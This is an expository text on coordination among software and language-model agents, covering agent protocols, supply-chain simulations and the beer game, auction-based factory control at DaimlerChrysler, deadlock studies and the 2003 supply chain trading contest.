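The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects language models to outside tools and data. Without a common protocol, linking 10 applications to 20 tools could take 200 separate adapters. With one, each application and each tool needs a single connector, or 30 in all. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), from 2025, lets one agent hand work to another. An A2A agent publishes a card that lists its abilities and how to reach it, and each task has a public state, such as working, completed or failed. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry body, the Agentic AI Foundation, that aims to prevent the kind of split KQML suffered.

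Neither MCP nor A2A supplies a dictionary of business terms. An MCP tool comes with a formal description of its inputs, so a program can check that a quantity is a whole number but not whether it counts lamps or cases. Yuan and colleagues compared 18 protocols and found that MCP has little or no built-in support for clarifying a request, keeping shared context or verifying that both sides understood the same thing. They rated A2A higher, partly because it lets an agent ask what an ambiguous request means before acting on it. The ratings are judgements based mainly on written specifications, and do not measure how often working agents ask for clarification.

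A2A's task states are visible to both sides, so they avoid Singh's objection to private beliefs. But a similar difficulty arises when an agent marks a task as completed, since the other side cannot see how it did the work. Xiong and colleagues point out that A2A agents can keep their plans, tools and instructions private. This suits companies that do not want to reveal their methods, but it makes it harder to trace faults and assign responsibility. Nobody has yet settled how to validate large numbers of agent cards.

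Language models make differences in vocabulary easier to handle. A 1990s program could do little with an unfamiliar term except report the problem, and *not-understood* was the only act that FIPA required every agent to support. A language model can usually match "qty" to "quantity", so companies no longer have to agree on every field name. But it may output a plausible interpretation when it should request clarification, and if the interpretation is wrong, no error message appears.

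Agora, another protocol in the survey by Yuan and colleagues, lets agents write their own shared vocabulary. Two agents first discuss in ordinary language what the fields and units mean, then save the result as a document with a unique code. Later messages include the code, and a simple program can process them without a language model. The shop and the lamp supplier would have to discuss what "cases" means only once, if one of their agents noticed the ambiguity.

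### Failures in teams of language models

Mert Cemri and colleagues, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, studied how such teams break down in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). Human experts examined 150 records of LLM agents working on shared tasks and sorted the failures into 14 types. Annotators who labelled the same records agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then applied the 14 types to more than 1,600 records from seven systems, whose tasks included programming and mathematics.

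About 44 per cent of the failures came from the design of the system. For example, agents repeated finished steps or did not recognise when to stop. Another 32 per cent occurred between agents, when they withheld information, ignored one another's input or failed to ask for clarification. The other 24 per cent were failures of checking, in which the team stopped too early or verified its work badly or not at all.

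In one failure that closely resembles the lamp order, a supervising agent tried to log in to a service with an email address as the user name. The agent responsible for the phone had instructions showing that the service expected a phone number, but it did not tell the supervisor, and the supervisor did not ask. The login failed repeatedly, although each agent could read everything the other wrote.

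Each of the seven systems had a single designer, so the study does not cover agents that belong to rival companies. Cemri and colleagues also tested remedies on ChatDev, a team of agents that imitates a software firm. Clearer role descriptions and a workflow with more checking raised its success rate on a set of programming tasks by about 15 percentage points, but ChatDev still failed more than half of the tasks. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

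## Inventory swings in a simulated supply chain with steady demand

The Toronto agents were built to contain disruptions such as a late shipment. In the late 1990s another group found that a chain of agents could produce large swings in stock even when nothing had gone wrong. Van Parunak and Steve Clark at ERIM, a research institute in Ann Arbor, ran the group's project, DASCh (Dynamical Analysis of Supply Chains), with Robert Savit and Rick Riolo of the University of Michigan. DASCh was purely a simulation, in which agents imitated firms so that the group could study how the firms affected one another. *Modeling Supply Chain Dynamics* (Swaminathan, Smith and Sadeh-Koniecpol, 1998) described a similar approach, with a library of software agents that represented retailers, manufacturers and transporters, from which a company could assemble a model of its own chain.

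The first DASCh experiments had four company agents in a line: a consumer, two manufacturers and a supplier. Each manufacturer had a planning agent that used a simple form of material requirements planning, a standard industrial method. The agent forecast demand, projected future stock and ordered early enough to keep stock from falling below a set level. Shipping agents simulated the delays in moving goods and orders. Parunak, Savit and Riolo (1998) wrote in *Agent-Based Modeling vs. Equation-Based Modeling* that they had expected this chain to do nothing interesting and serve as a baseline for later changes. Instead, it distorted orders and stocks in four ways.

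### Amplification, correlation, persistence and oscillation

To study amplification, the group had the consumer place independent random orders averaging 100 a week. Capacity never limited the manufacturers. The first manufacturer's orders still varied more than the consumer's, and the second's varied more still, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect.

In the same runs, a manufacturer's large orders tended to follow other large orders, and small ones tended to follow small ones, although the consumer's orders had no such pattern. A supplier at the far end of the chain could easily mistake this correlation for a real trend in demand.

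Persistence appeared when the consumer permanently raised its weekly demand by 10 units. The planning agents forecast demand from a weighted average of the past 39 weeks, and the second manufacturer's orders fluctuated between 100 and 125 for 31 to 47 weeks, depending on which spike counts as the last. After the group shortened the average to 20 weeks, another increase of 10 disturbed orders for only 22 to 29 weeks, but they ranged from 110 to 145. The longer average therefore produced smaller swings that lasted longer.

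Unlike the previous three effects, the last one, an oscillation in stocks, arose without any change at the consumer's end.

### Calculating the oscillation

In this experiment, the consumer ordered the same amount at every step, and the supplier delivered exactly what it had promised, on time. Each manufacturer could process only 100 units a step. Orders and stocks soon became constant when demand was below 100, but the manufacturers' stocks began to rise and fall when it was above 100.

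Inventory swings because a manufacturer ships an order only if its stock and the current step's output together cover the whole order. Otherwise it ships nothing and waits.

Suppose demand is 110 and the stock starts at zero. In the first step the factory makes 100 units, cannot fill the order and keeps all 100. In the second step it has 200, ships 110 and keeps 90. The stock then falls by 10 a step until it reaches zero, and the cycle begins again. The table shows the stock left after each step at the three levels of demand the group tried.

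| Demand per step | Stock left after each step | Steps in a cycle | Orders shipped per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 100, 90, 80, 70, 60, 50, 40, 30, 20, 10, 0 | 11 | 10 |
| 150 | 100, 50, 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 220 | 100, 200, 80, 180, 60, 160, 40, 140, 20, 120, 0 | 11 | 5 |

At a demand of 110, the stock swings by 100 units although demand exceeds capacity by only 10. At a demand of 220, the factory needs more than two steps' output for each order, so the stock mostly alternates between rising and falling. The peaks of this faster swing fall from 200 to 120 over the 11 steps.

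All three sequences come from the remainder function, as Parunak, in *The DASCh Experience*, showed. After $t$ steps the factory has made $100t$ units and shipped some whole number of orders. The stock left over must be smaller than one order, because otherwise the factory would have shipped another. If $D$ is the demand per step, the stock is therefore what remains when $100t$ is divided by $D$:

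$$I_t = 100t \bmod D.$$

The stock returns to zero at the first step $t$ for which $100t$ is a multiple of the demand $D$. This takes $D/\gcd(100, D)$ steps, where gcd is the greatest common divisor. For a demand of 150 the divisor is 50, which gives 3 steps, and for 110 it is 10, which gives 11. The length of the cycle depends on this divisor and hardly at all on the size of the overload. A demand of 111 would produce a cycle of 111 steps, and a demand of 200 would produce a cycle of 2.

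The double rhythm at 220 cannot develop into chaos, in which tiny differences grow until prediction fails, although similar behaviour does in some other systems. The possible stock levels can be placed around a circle that runs from 0 to $D$, where $D$ and 0 are the same point. Every step moves the stock 100 units around the circle, so two factories that start one unit apart stay one unit apart. If the ratio of demand to capacity were irrational, the stock would never repeat exactly, but small differences still would not grow. Parunak reached the same conclusion with a related geometric argument, and limited it to the rules in this model.

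### If the factory may ship part of an order

Under the fill-or-wait rule, a factory that faces a steady demand of 110 falls one more order behind every 11 steps. In the simulation, this backlog also hid the causes of later changes. When the consumer raised its orders from 110 to 150 at step 133, the pattern in the first manufacturer's stock changed at step 145. When the consumer raised them to 220 at step 228, the pattern did not change until step 288.

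Between steps 133 and 228 the consumer placed 95 orders of 150, and by step 228 the factory had shipped about 55 of them. The other 40 needed one and a half steps each, so the stock did not change until 60 steps later, at step 288. A manager looking for a recent cause of the change would not have found one.

Few customers would keep ordering from a factory that could never catch up, and the factory would probably raise its price or add capacity. The long cycles are therefore more plausible during a temporary overload than as a permanent state.

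Partial shipments remove the oscillation. A factory that sends whatever it has makes 100 units and ships 100 at every step, and its stock stays at zero. Over 11 steps, its deliveries (1,100 units) and its backlog are the same as under the fill-or-wait rule, so the rule does not cause the shortage. It does make the factory hold goods that the customer has already ordered, on average 50 units when demand is 110 and 100 units when demand is 220.

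Some firms have a good reason to wait, because a truck must leave full or because the customer can use only a complete set of parts. Partial shipments also increase the number of deliveries, from 5 to 11 per cycle when demand is 220. For other firms, the swings result from a rule they could simply change. Parunak suspected that similar thresholds caused other unexplained fluctuations in factories.

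Differential equations were then the usual tool for studying supply chains. A model built from them reproduced the oscillation, but it could not reproduce amplification, correlation or persistence because it left out the planning agents' forecasts.

### Operational and human causes of the bullwhip effect

In the DASCh oscillation, stocks swing while the consumer's orders stay constant, whereas the bullwhip effect concerns swings in orders. In 1997 Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang traced the bullwhip effect to four operational causes, each of which can give an individual firm good reason to let its orders swing more. A firm that updates its forecast treats a rise in orders as a trend and also raises its target stock. A firm that orders in batches sends its supplier nothing for weeks and then a large order. Price changes encourage customers to stock up when goods are cheap. Rationing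 in a shortage leads customers to ask for more than they need, as rivals did in a trading contest in 2003.

However, amplification does not need unusual behaviour. *Booms, Busts, and Beer* (Sterman, 2015) gives the example of a factory that sells 10,000 units a week when demand jumps to 11,000. Raising output takes four weeks, so the stock falls by 4,000 units. To restore it, the factory must temporarily make more than 11,000 a week, so its suppliers see a larger jump in demand than it did. This effect is easy to miss, and in a group of 225 students at the MIT Sloan School of Management, only 44 per cent drew production rising above orders.

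But Sterman blames repeated overshooting and undershooting on people. His main evidence is the beer game, which Jay Forrester of MIT devised in the late 1950s to teach managers. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they receive goods, fill the orders they can and decide how much to order from the next firm up the chain. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week and an unfilled order for one costs $1.00. Orders and deliveries take time. Customers buy 4 cases a week at first, then 8 for the rest of the game.

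Despite this single small change, first-time players' costs average about ten times the lowest possible. The factory's production swings about four times as much as customer demand and peaks some 15 weeks after the change. Sterman found that a simple rule explained 71 per cent of the variation in 44 players' orders:

$$\text{order} = \text{expected demand} + \alpha\,(S' - \text{stock} - \beta \times \text{goods on order}),$$

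or zero if the result is negative. Here $S'$ is a target, $\alpha$ is the share of the shortfall that a player tries to correct each week, and $\beta$ is the weight given to goods ordered but not yet received. A careful player would set $\beta$ at 1. The average was 0.34, and for a third of the players it was indistinguishable from zero.

One player in charge of a factory had an $\alpha$ of 0.8 and a $\beta$ of zero. If that player is 10 cases short and deliveries take three weeks, the player orders 8 extra cases a week for three weeks, because the stock still looks low. The player then receives 24 extra cases to fill a gap of 10 and stops ordering.

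In an experiment published in 2006, Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue tested how much human judgement mattered. They told every player how customer demand varied and removed any reason for batching, hoarding or buying early. The bullwhip effect remained, partly because players still gave too little weight to goods on order (recounted in Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026, *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*). Hau Lee's four causes can all operate in real industries, but removing them does not eliminate the bullwhip effect while people order in this way.

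### Programs that learned to play

Software agents account for the orders they have already placed unless their rules leave those orders out. Kimbrough, Wu and Zhong (2002), in *Computers Play the Beer Game*, replaced the game's four players with agents that learned through a genetic algorithm. The program began with random rules, scored each set by the chain's total cost over 35 weeks, and bred the next generation mainly from the lower-cost sets. Under every rule, an agent that received an order for $x$ ordered $x$ plus or minus a fixed number.

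With the game's usual demand, all four agents learned to order exactly what their customer had ordered, which is the best policy in that case. They did much better than the business students and undergraduates who played the same game. In a harder version, demand varied randomly between 0 and 15 cases and delivery times varied randomly up to four weeks. The agents learned to add one or two cases to each order, which cut the total cost to 2,555, compared with 7,463 if they had only passed orders on.

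Kimbrough and colleagues reported that the agents had eliminated the bullwhip effect when demand was random, but the form of the rules made that almost certain. Adding a fixed number to every order raises the average without changing the variation, so no such rule can amplify a swing. The rules also did not let agents respond to their own stock, a response that had led human players to make mistakes. However, an agent that always orders one case more than it sells gains a case every week. Kimbrough and colleagues acknowledged that over a long enough game, only some version of passing orders on could be best.

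*A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game* describes a later program that used a neural network to learn by trial and error. It placed near-optimal orders when its teammates followed an order-up-to rule, ordering enough each week to bring stock plus goods on order back to a fixed target. When the teammates imitated human ordering, the program did significantly better than the order-up-to rule would have, which suggests that a sensible rule for a well-run chain is not always the best one to follow among people who overreact.

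### Language models in the beer game

LLM agents can take stock, deliveries and warnings into account without a programmer fixing the form of the rule. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had each model play all four positions in 30 games of 25 weeks, and compared the results with those of more than 100 students at Georgia Tech. Without special preparation, GPT-5 mini had costs 33 per cent below the students', and Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, 77 per cent below.

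Costs varied widely between identical games. GPT-5 mini's cost averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in the worst game, and Qwen's averaged 1,585 and reached 2,847. The same researchers had written in a 2025 magazine article, *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, that the newest models "overcame the bullwhip effect". In later experiments they found another form of it, which they call the agent bullwhip. The same model orders different amounts in the same situation, and these differences grow from week to week and as orders pass up the chain.

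One experiment with language-model agents comes close to the steady conditions of DASCh. Customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, yet the agents' orders varied from one game to the next, only slightly at the retailer and much more further up the chain. The cause is different from that in DASCh, where the stocks repeat exactly and anyone who knows the shipping rule can calculate them. The language models' early decisions differ slightly at random, and those differences change the stocks that later decisions depend on.

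Asking Qwen for 10 or 100 answers and taking the most common one did not make its orders more consistent. A spending limit prevented very large orders, lowered Qwen's average cost by 22 per cent and cut the worst result by 45 per cent. Further training on simulated games reduced the average cost from 1,585 to 952.

That training succeeded only when all four positions shared one model. When Long and colleagues trained a separate model for each position on that position's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. They take this as evidence that agents must learn from the costs of the whole chain. But in the most successful shared training, each order was also judged by the later costs of the agent that placed it. The benefit may therefore have come from one model learning what happens in all four positions. Separate firms could not easily copy this without pooling their records.

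Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, used the conditions of Croson and Donohue's experiment, with random demand between 0 and 8 cases, and told each agent to minimise its own costs. They ran each arrangement 32 times for 20 periods. Order variance rose by 74 to 82 per cent in chains made up entirely of DeepSeek or GPT models. Like Sterman's players, the agents gave too little weight to goods on order.

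Replacing one agent above the retailer with a stronger model lowered that agent's own costs but raised the total for the chain. The stronger agent received only its neighbour's distorted orders and reacted to them in its own interest. When Jiang and colleagues showed every agent the others' stocks and backlogs, orders varied less in every arrangement. With GPT-5 in all four positions, the average variance fell from 31 to 14. Results with human players are less consistent. In a repeat of Croson and Donohue's experiment at two universities, sharing this information had a clear effect at only one.

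Two studies from November 2026 appear to disagree about whether current models still produce the bullwhip effect. Joo and colleagues ran simulated supply chains with Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In normal conditions, orders varied less than customer demand at every position, so there was no bullwhip effect. Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, tested three smaller models and found that the retailer's orders varied 7 to 25 times as much as demand, and the supplier's varied 13 to 179 times as much.

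Model size may be one reason, but the games also differed. Joo and colleagues told the agents exactly how demand varied and asked them to minimise the cost of the whole chain. Each of Amar's agents ran a company for its own profit, and customers who found nothing in stock left. Two of the three models also ordered in batches. A retailer run by GPT-6 Luna typically ordered nothing for a period or two and then 18 or 24 units, although the game had no delivery charge to make large orders cheaper.

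The exact figures are unreliable, as Amar points out. The study used three sequences of demand, each lasting 12 periods. When Amar reran GPT-6 Luna on one of them without changing anything, the supplier's figure went from 8 to 134. Both runs still showed amplification at every position, so that finding is more reliable than any ranking of the models or any estimate of how they respond to a disruption.

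The supply chains that Joo and colleagues tested did worse once a warning arrived. In their version of the game, an importer received its goods through a port, which a typhoon had an even chance of closing for three days. All four companies received a warning six days before the possible closure and an update four days later. Under an order-up-to rule, the chain could save a little money if only the importer added stock, equal to about half of the expected shortage. The LLM agents mostly stocked up at the retailer and wholesaler as well, which drew goods away from the importer just before its supply might stop.

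The warning raised average cost by about 7 per cent in the Opus chain and about 16 per cent in the Sonnet chain, with increases in all ten demand sequences. The increases for the two GPT models were too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the extra stock came from orders placed under the first warning, which the agents could not cancel when the storm turned away.

Sonnet's agents also kept ordering more while the port was closed, although none of those goods could arrive until it reopened. They gave goods on order at most 27 per cent of the weight they gave to stock, less than the 34 per cent Sterman measured in people. For the other three models, the figure was 47 to 90 per cent. All four models ran at a low reasoning setting, and Joo and colleagues did not test whether more reasoning, or a prompt that gave the total of stock and goods on order, would correct the mistake.

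## The DaimlerChrysler cylinder-head line run by auctions

In the 1990s, two carmakers put bidding agents in charge of real machinery, whereas the DASCh factories existed only in software. General Motors was first. From 1990, agents for the paint booths at its truck plant in Fort Wayne, Indiana, bid for the trucks the booths would paint.

Changing the colour in a paint booth means cleaning the equipment, which takes time and wastes the paint left in the pipes. GM could have collected all the white trucks and painted them together, but Kelly (1998) points out in *Embrace the Swarm* that finished bodies would then have held up the line while they waited for others of the same colour.

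At most plants a central controller planned every truck's route, and one fault could upset the whole plan. At Fort Wayne a separate program ran each of the ten booths. According to Berreby's *Between Chaos and Order*, the lowest bid won each truck, and a tie went to the nearest booth. A booth with a long queue bid zero to decline more work. In Kelly's account, a booth bid for a truck when it was already spraying the colour that truck needed.

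Both accounts give a saving of $1.5 million a year. Berreby attributes the figure to an engineer at Flavors Technology, the consulting firm that designed the system, so it is a supplier's estimate.

The booths were myopic agents. Suppose a red truck arrives when one booth is set to white and another to black. Either booth would have to change colour, so their bids are equal based on colour alone. The black booth should take the red truck if the next trucks are white, and the white booth should take it if they are black. In *Wasp-based Agents for Distributed Factory Coordination*, Cicirello and Smith (2004) simulated a paint shop whose booths adapted their bidding as trucks arrived, without knowing the coming colours. Their system made fewer colour changes than GM's original bidding rule.

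### An auction for the next operation

DaimlerChrysler used auctions for a harder job, in which each part had to visit several machines. In 1999 the company installed its Production 2000+ system at its engine plant in Stuttgart-Untertürkheim to make cylinder heads, the castings that close the top of an engine's cylinders. The control software, described in Bussmann and Schild's *Self-Organizing Manufacturing Control* (2000), had one agent for each part, each machine and each conveyor switch.

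Each operation had at least two machines that could perform it, so a single breakdown would not stop production. One conveyor ran forward past the machines, another ran back, and a third carried parts into and out of the machines. A part could therefore bypass a busy machine or return to an earlier one.

The software chose a machine for each part as late as possible. Whenever a part entered the system or left a machine, its agent held an auction for the operations due next. The procedure was a contract net without prices.

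Suppose a part needs drilling, then threading, then washing. Its agent announces this sequence to the machines further along the line. A machine that can drill and has room replies with how many parts it already has and how many of the operations, starting with drilling, it could do in a row. The table shows five machines, each with a limit of four parts.

| Machine | Operations it can do | Parts it has | Response |
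|---|---|---|---|
| A | drilling | 2 | bids 2 parts, 1 operation |
| B | drilling, threading | 3 | bids 3 parts, 2 operations |
| C | drilling, threading | 2 | bids 2 parts, 2 operations |
| D | drilling, threading | 4 | no bid, because it is full |
| E | threading, washing | 0 | no bid, because it cannot drill |

The part's agent first narrows the choice to the machines with the fewest parts, A and C. It then chooses C because C can do more operations. If A had held only one part, A would have won, and this part would have needed another auction for the threading.

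The part then travels to C through several switches. Each switch sends it along the direct route if that route is free. Otherwise the switch diverts the part and raises its priority by one. Parts with a higher priority go first at later switches. Without this priority rule, a part might circle the conveyors indefinitely.

A machine bids even while it is out of order, because the fault may be over by the time the part arrives. If the fault lasts, parts accumulate until the machine reaches its limit and stops bidding, and later parts go to other machines.

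### How a bottleneck reaches the loading station

The number of parts in each bid is the machine's virtual buffer. It includes the parts waiting for the machine, $P_{\text{in}}$, and the parts that the machine has finished but that no other machine has yet accepted, $P_{\text{out}}$. In the basic version, a machine may bid only while

$$P_{\text{in}} + P_{\text{out}} < P_{\text{max}}.$$

Suppose machine C has one part waiting and three finished parts that cannot move on. Its virtual buffer counts all four parts, so C does not bid. If only the waiting part counted, C would look nearly idle, and more parts would come and crowd the conveyor around it.

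This rule passes the effect of a bottleneck back along the line. Suppose a simplified line has one drilling machine, one threading machine and one washer, each with a limit of four parts, and the washer breaks down. The washer accepts parts until it has four, then stops bidding. The threading machine keeps working, but no machine bids for its finished parts, and once it has four it stops bidding too. The drilling machine then fills up in the same way. New parts at the loading station now get no bids, so the station stops feeding parts into the line. The three machines never hold more than 12 parts in total, however long the repair takes. If the washer is slow instead of broken, the machines before it slow to its pace.

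No program has to locate the bottleneck. The bottleneck's effect spreads along whichever routes the current parts need, which can change from one part to the next. Unlike a player in the beer game, a machine on this line makes no forecast, and its neighbours receive no information from it except whether it has room.

Full conveyors would eventually hold back the loading station anyway, but a jam also traps parts that have somewhere to go, and it can last long after the original fault is over. A machine's limit should therefore never exceed the space on its own stretch of conveyor.

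The simple count is not enough for a line that makes several products, because a machine might fill up with finished parts of one type and then refuse parts of another type that could have moved on. Bussmann and Schild wrote that machines could handle this by also tracking the types of the parts waiting to leave, but they did not publish the details.

### Two full machines, each waiting for the other

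Limiting the number of parts at each machine can cause deadlock when parts can move backwards, as they do in many factories when a part needs repair. Suppose machines M1 and M2 have a limit of three parts each and are both full. Every part at M1 must go next to M2, and every part at M2 must go back to M1. Neither machine will bid for another part until one of its own leaves, but none can leave until the other machine bids. Finishing more work does not help, because finished parts still count towards the limit.

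This is a deadlock, a circle of agents in which each waits for the next. It can stop a whole production line even though each machine is following a sensible rule.

To prevent it, the designers divided the permitted routes into forward ones, which follow the main direction of manufacture, and backward ones. They also changed the bidding rule so that full machines also bid, but with an overflow warning. A part's agent may accept such a bid only if every bid carries a warning and no machine further forward can do the work at all. It then makes an *enforcement award*, and the machine must take the part despite its limit.

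In the example, a part at M2 can only go back to M1, so the part's agent forces M1 to take it. M1 now has four parts and M2 has two. M2 then has room and bids normally for a part from M1, which brings both machines back to three without the total ever going above six.

Bussmann and Schild proved that these rules prevent deadlock as long as the forward routes never form a circle and every backward route between two machines reverses a forward path. A part waits for a full machine ahead if that machine could do the work, but it never has to wait for a full machine behind it, because it can force an award. Deadlock would therefore require a circle of machines each waiting for one further forward, which is impossible because the forward routes never form a circle.

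The proof that forced awards cannot overfill the system also requires that parts from outside a loop enter it only at the machine to which the backward route returns, which is M1 in the example. If a third machine could also send parts straight to M2, an outside part could take M2's free place just after the forced award, leaving four parts at M1 and three at M2. Another forced award and another outside part would raise the total to eight, and so on until the conveyor jammed. If M1 is the only entrance, no outside part can enter while M1 is over its limit.

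Even on a line without deadlocks, a part can be left waiting if other parts keep winning the free places. The published auction did not guarantee every part a turn, and the prototype had an extra mechanism for this. Bussmann and Schild mention two possible mechanisms. Parts could have budgets and pay a tax to the parts they displaced, which would require a central board showing all demands and bids. Alternatively, each machine could keep a waiting list, which would not require a central board.

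### Deadlocks between language models

Computer scientists usually explain deadlock with a puzzle that Edsger Dijkstra published in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, nobody can eat.

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested LLM agents on this puzzle, letting them pick up a fork, put their forks down or wait. A game counted as deadlocked if a round ended with every fork taken and nobody holding two, or if time ran out before everyone had eaten enough. When five copies of a model acted at the same time without exchanging messages, games deadlocked 25 per cent of the time with GPT-5.2, 55 per cent with Claude Opus 4.5 and 90 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that chose their moves at random deadlocked in only 13 per cent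 of games. Copies of one model tend to make identical choices, which can cause deadlock in this puzzle.

Simple changes helped Gemini, the worst performer. It had no deadlocks in 20 games when the prompt included an instruction for even-numbered philosophers to start with the right fork and odd-numbered ones with the left. Telling the agents to pause at random before picking up a fork worked equally well, as did three rounds of messages before every move. One round of messages left the deadlock rate at 87 per cent, probably because the agents couldn't revise their plans after reading one another's.

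Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's ability, decides whether agents deadlock. Their results for Gemini show that the protocol can make a large difference, but they tested these remedies only on Gemini, and it did worse than Claude and GPT-5.2 under the same protocol. Twenty games without a deadlock are also compatible with a true deadlock rate of up to 16 per cent. The DaimlerChrysler proof covers every run in which the agents obey the rules, and its agents were programmed so that they could not break them. Gemini, by contrast, did what it had announced only 76 per cent of the time in the games with three rounds of messages.

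Training does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), the small open model Qwen3-14B deadlocked in 87 to 90 per cent of games, both before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The reward was a poor measure of coordination because agents could score highly in games where nobody ate.

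### From simulation to five years of production

DaimlerChrysler first tested its auctions in simulation, using real product types, machining times and breakdown patterns. In a typical run, 36 machines worked for 63 hours and produced 70.54 parts an hour, about 99.7 per cent of the theoretical maximum of 70.73. Existing lines reached at most 75 per cent.

The new line also had interchangeable machines and flexible conveyors, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to the auctions. Bussmann and Schild did not test a central controller on the same equipment. In the office-cooling experiments, most of the market's apparent advantage disappeared in that comparison.

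They also simulated a more irregular factory, in which each part could differ from the one before. They called the performance satisfactory, but the process was too complex for them to calculate the best possible result.

The real line began with six machines, installed as a bypass to an existing production line. In performance tests, its throughput was close to the simulation's prediction. DaimlerChrysler then moved it, added two machines and an automatic loader, and put it into regular production. It made cylinder heads for a four-cylinder diesel engine in the Mercedes-Benz C- and E-Class (Bussmann 2003, *An Agent-Oriented Design Methodology for Production Control*). It ran for five years, until the company stopped making that cylinder head.

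Five years of daily use is much stronger evidence of reliability than any simulation in the earlier sections. But the line in use had eight machines, and the 36-machine version was only simulated.

### Why DaimlerChrysler did not build another

The system was a technical success but not a good investment, so DaimlerChrysler never built another of its kind. The flexible conveyors cost money immediately, but their main benefit depended on future changes in products or manufacturing methods. Suppose the extra equipment costs €3 million and would save €10 million if the company later had to make a major change. If the chance of such a change is one in five, the expected saving is only €2 million, and the equipment is worth buying only if higher output makes up the remaining €1 million.

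In practice, a line rarely made more than two or three major product variants at once. Gantry loaders, which move parts between machines from an overhead rail, could handle that much variety. They raised output about as much as the prototype did and cost less, and DaimlerChrysler chose them for nearly all its later lines. In production, the prototype had made the cylinder head of only one engine, which made little use of its flexibility. A factory that makes many different products in small numbers might have chosen differently.

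Bussmann wrote in 2003 that the line proved both the industrial feasibility and the economic benefits of agents, but the company's later purchases suggest otherwise about the economics. Bussmann also noted that each new installation would bring further costs, because the software had to be redesigned for every type of production. A related engine-assembly project, tested in simulation, needed agents for vehicles and docking stations rather than for individual engines, and the docking stations held elections to find the one closest to a bottleneck. Few control engineers knew enough about agents to design such a system themselves.

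### Honest bids under one owner

DaimlerChrysler avoided the disputes over vocabulary and the separate investment decisions that held back agents working between companies. One authority designed all the agents and could program every machine to report its true virtual buffer, so a single round of bidding without payments was enough. Bussmann and Schild saw no need for a Vickrey auction, a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays or receives the second-best price, which makes honest bidding the best strategy.

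The same rules would work badly if each machine belonged to a contractor paid for every part it processed. A contractor with three parts waiting could report only one and win another, which would wait while a rival's machine stood idle. A contractor could also refuse an enforcement award, since the extra part would take up its space to solve another contractor's problem. If M1's owner refused in the earlier example, both machines would stay full and the deadlock would return.

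## The race for components in the 2003 supply chain trading contest

DaimlerChrysler could rely on honest bids because one authority had programmed every machine. In the Trading Agent Competition, a series of contests in simulated markets, each trading agent belongs to a different research team that wants it to earn the most. Norman Sadeh, who co-wrote the 1998 library of supply-chain agents, proposed a supply chain version of the competition in 2002. Collins, Ketter and Sadeh explain in *Pushing the Limits of Rational Agents* (2010) that this version built on the earlier work's view of a supply chain as a set of firms with separate interests. Twenty agents entered the first contest, in 2003.

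### Six computer makers and eight suppliers

In each game, six agents ran rival makers of personal computers for 220 simulated days, each lasting 15 seconds. They bought processors, motherboards, memory and hard disks from eight suppliers, assembled 16 models of computer and sold them to customers. The suppliers and customers were also programs, but they followed fixed rules that every team could read. The agent with the most money at the end won, and unsold parts and computers counted for nothing.

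Trading resembled a contract net with prices. An agent could send each supplier up to ten requests a day, each stating a quantity and a delivery date. The supplier replied the next day with offers, which the agent had to accept or reject immediately. Customers, in turn, asked the agents for quotes and accepted the lowest one within their price limit.

Each supplier made two kinds of component, about 500 units of each a day. Together the suppliers could provide parts for about 2,000 computers a day. Average customer demand drifted at random between about 840 and 3,360 computers a day, and no agent knew at the start which way it would go.

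### Half price on the first day

A supplier's price depended on how much of its capacity was still free. Let $b$ be a component's base price, $i$ the number of days until delivery, and $F$ the number of units the supplier could still make in that time. The price per unit was

$$p = b\left(1 - 0.5\,\frac{F}{500\,i}\right).$$

For example, a component has a base price of $100, and the supplier can make 15,000 units for delivery in 30 days. If all of that capacity is free, the price is $50. If earlier requests have taken 9,000 units, 6,000 remain and the price is $80, rising to $100 when no capacity is left.

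On day 0, the first day, all supplier capacity was available and every component cost half its base price, the lowest price possible. Suppliers also set the price before subtracting the new request from their capacity, so 10,000 units cost no more per unit than ten. *Value-Driven Procurement in the TAC Supply Chain Game*, by Kiekintveld, Wellman and colleagues, reports that one finalist, WhiteBear, bought all its components on day 0 and paid exactly half the base price.

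Customers' price limits ranged from 75 to 125 per cent of the combined base price of a computer's parts, so parts at half price looked like a safe profit, but the cheap capacity ran out before the end of the day. Each supplier repeatedly picked an agent at random and answered its most important request, until it had answered every request. In *Analysis and Design of Supply-Driven Strategies in TAC SCM*, Ketter, Kryzhnyaya and colleagues (2004) found that when customer demand was high, the offers an agent received on the first day were correlated with its final result, so some of the difference between winners and losers was luck.

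### How early buying spread

The University of Michigan team, which included Michael Wellman, the designer of WALRAS, wrote the fullest account of the race. *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, by Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues, traced the first aggressive purchase to TacTex, an agent from the University of Texas. In its first qualifying game, TacTex asked every supplier for 8,000 units of each component on day 0, and it went on to lead the qualifying round.

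More agents bought heavily on day 0 during the first seeding round in July. By the second round, all nine agents ranked above Michigan's were doing it. Nobody discussed the tactic on the contest's message boards, possibly because the teams did not want to alert rivals.

Each large early order left the other agents with less supplier capacity and higher prices, which gave them more reason to order early too. Agents could end up requesting all the components they expected to use in the whole game. They were then committed to those parts before they knew how many computers customers wanted. An agent could also get plenty of one component but wait months for another, leaving its factory unable to assemble anything.

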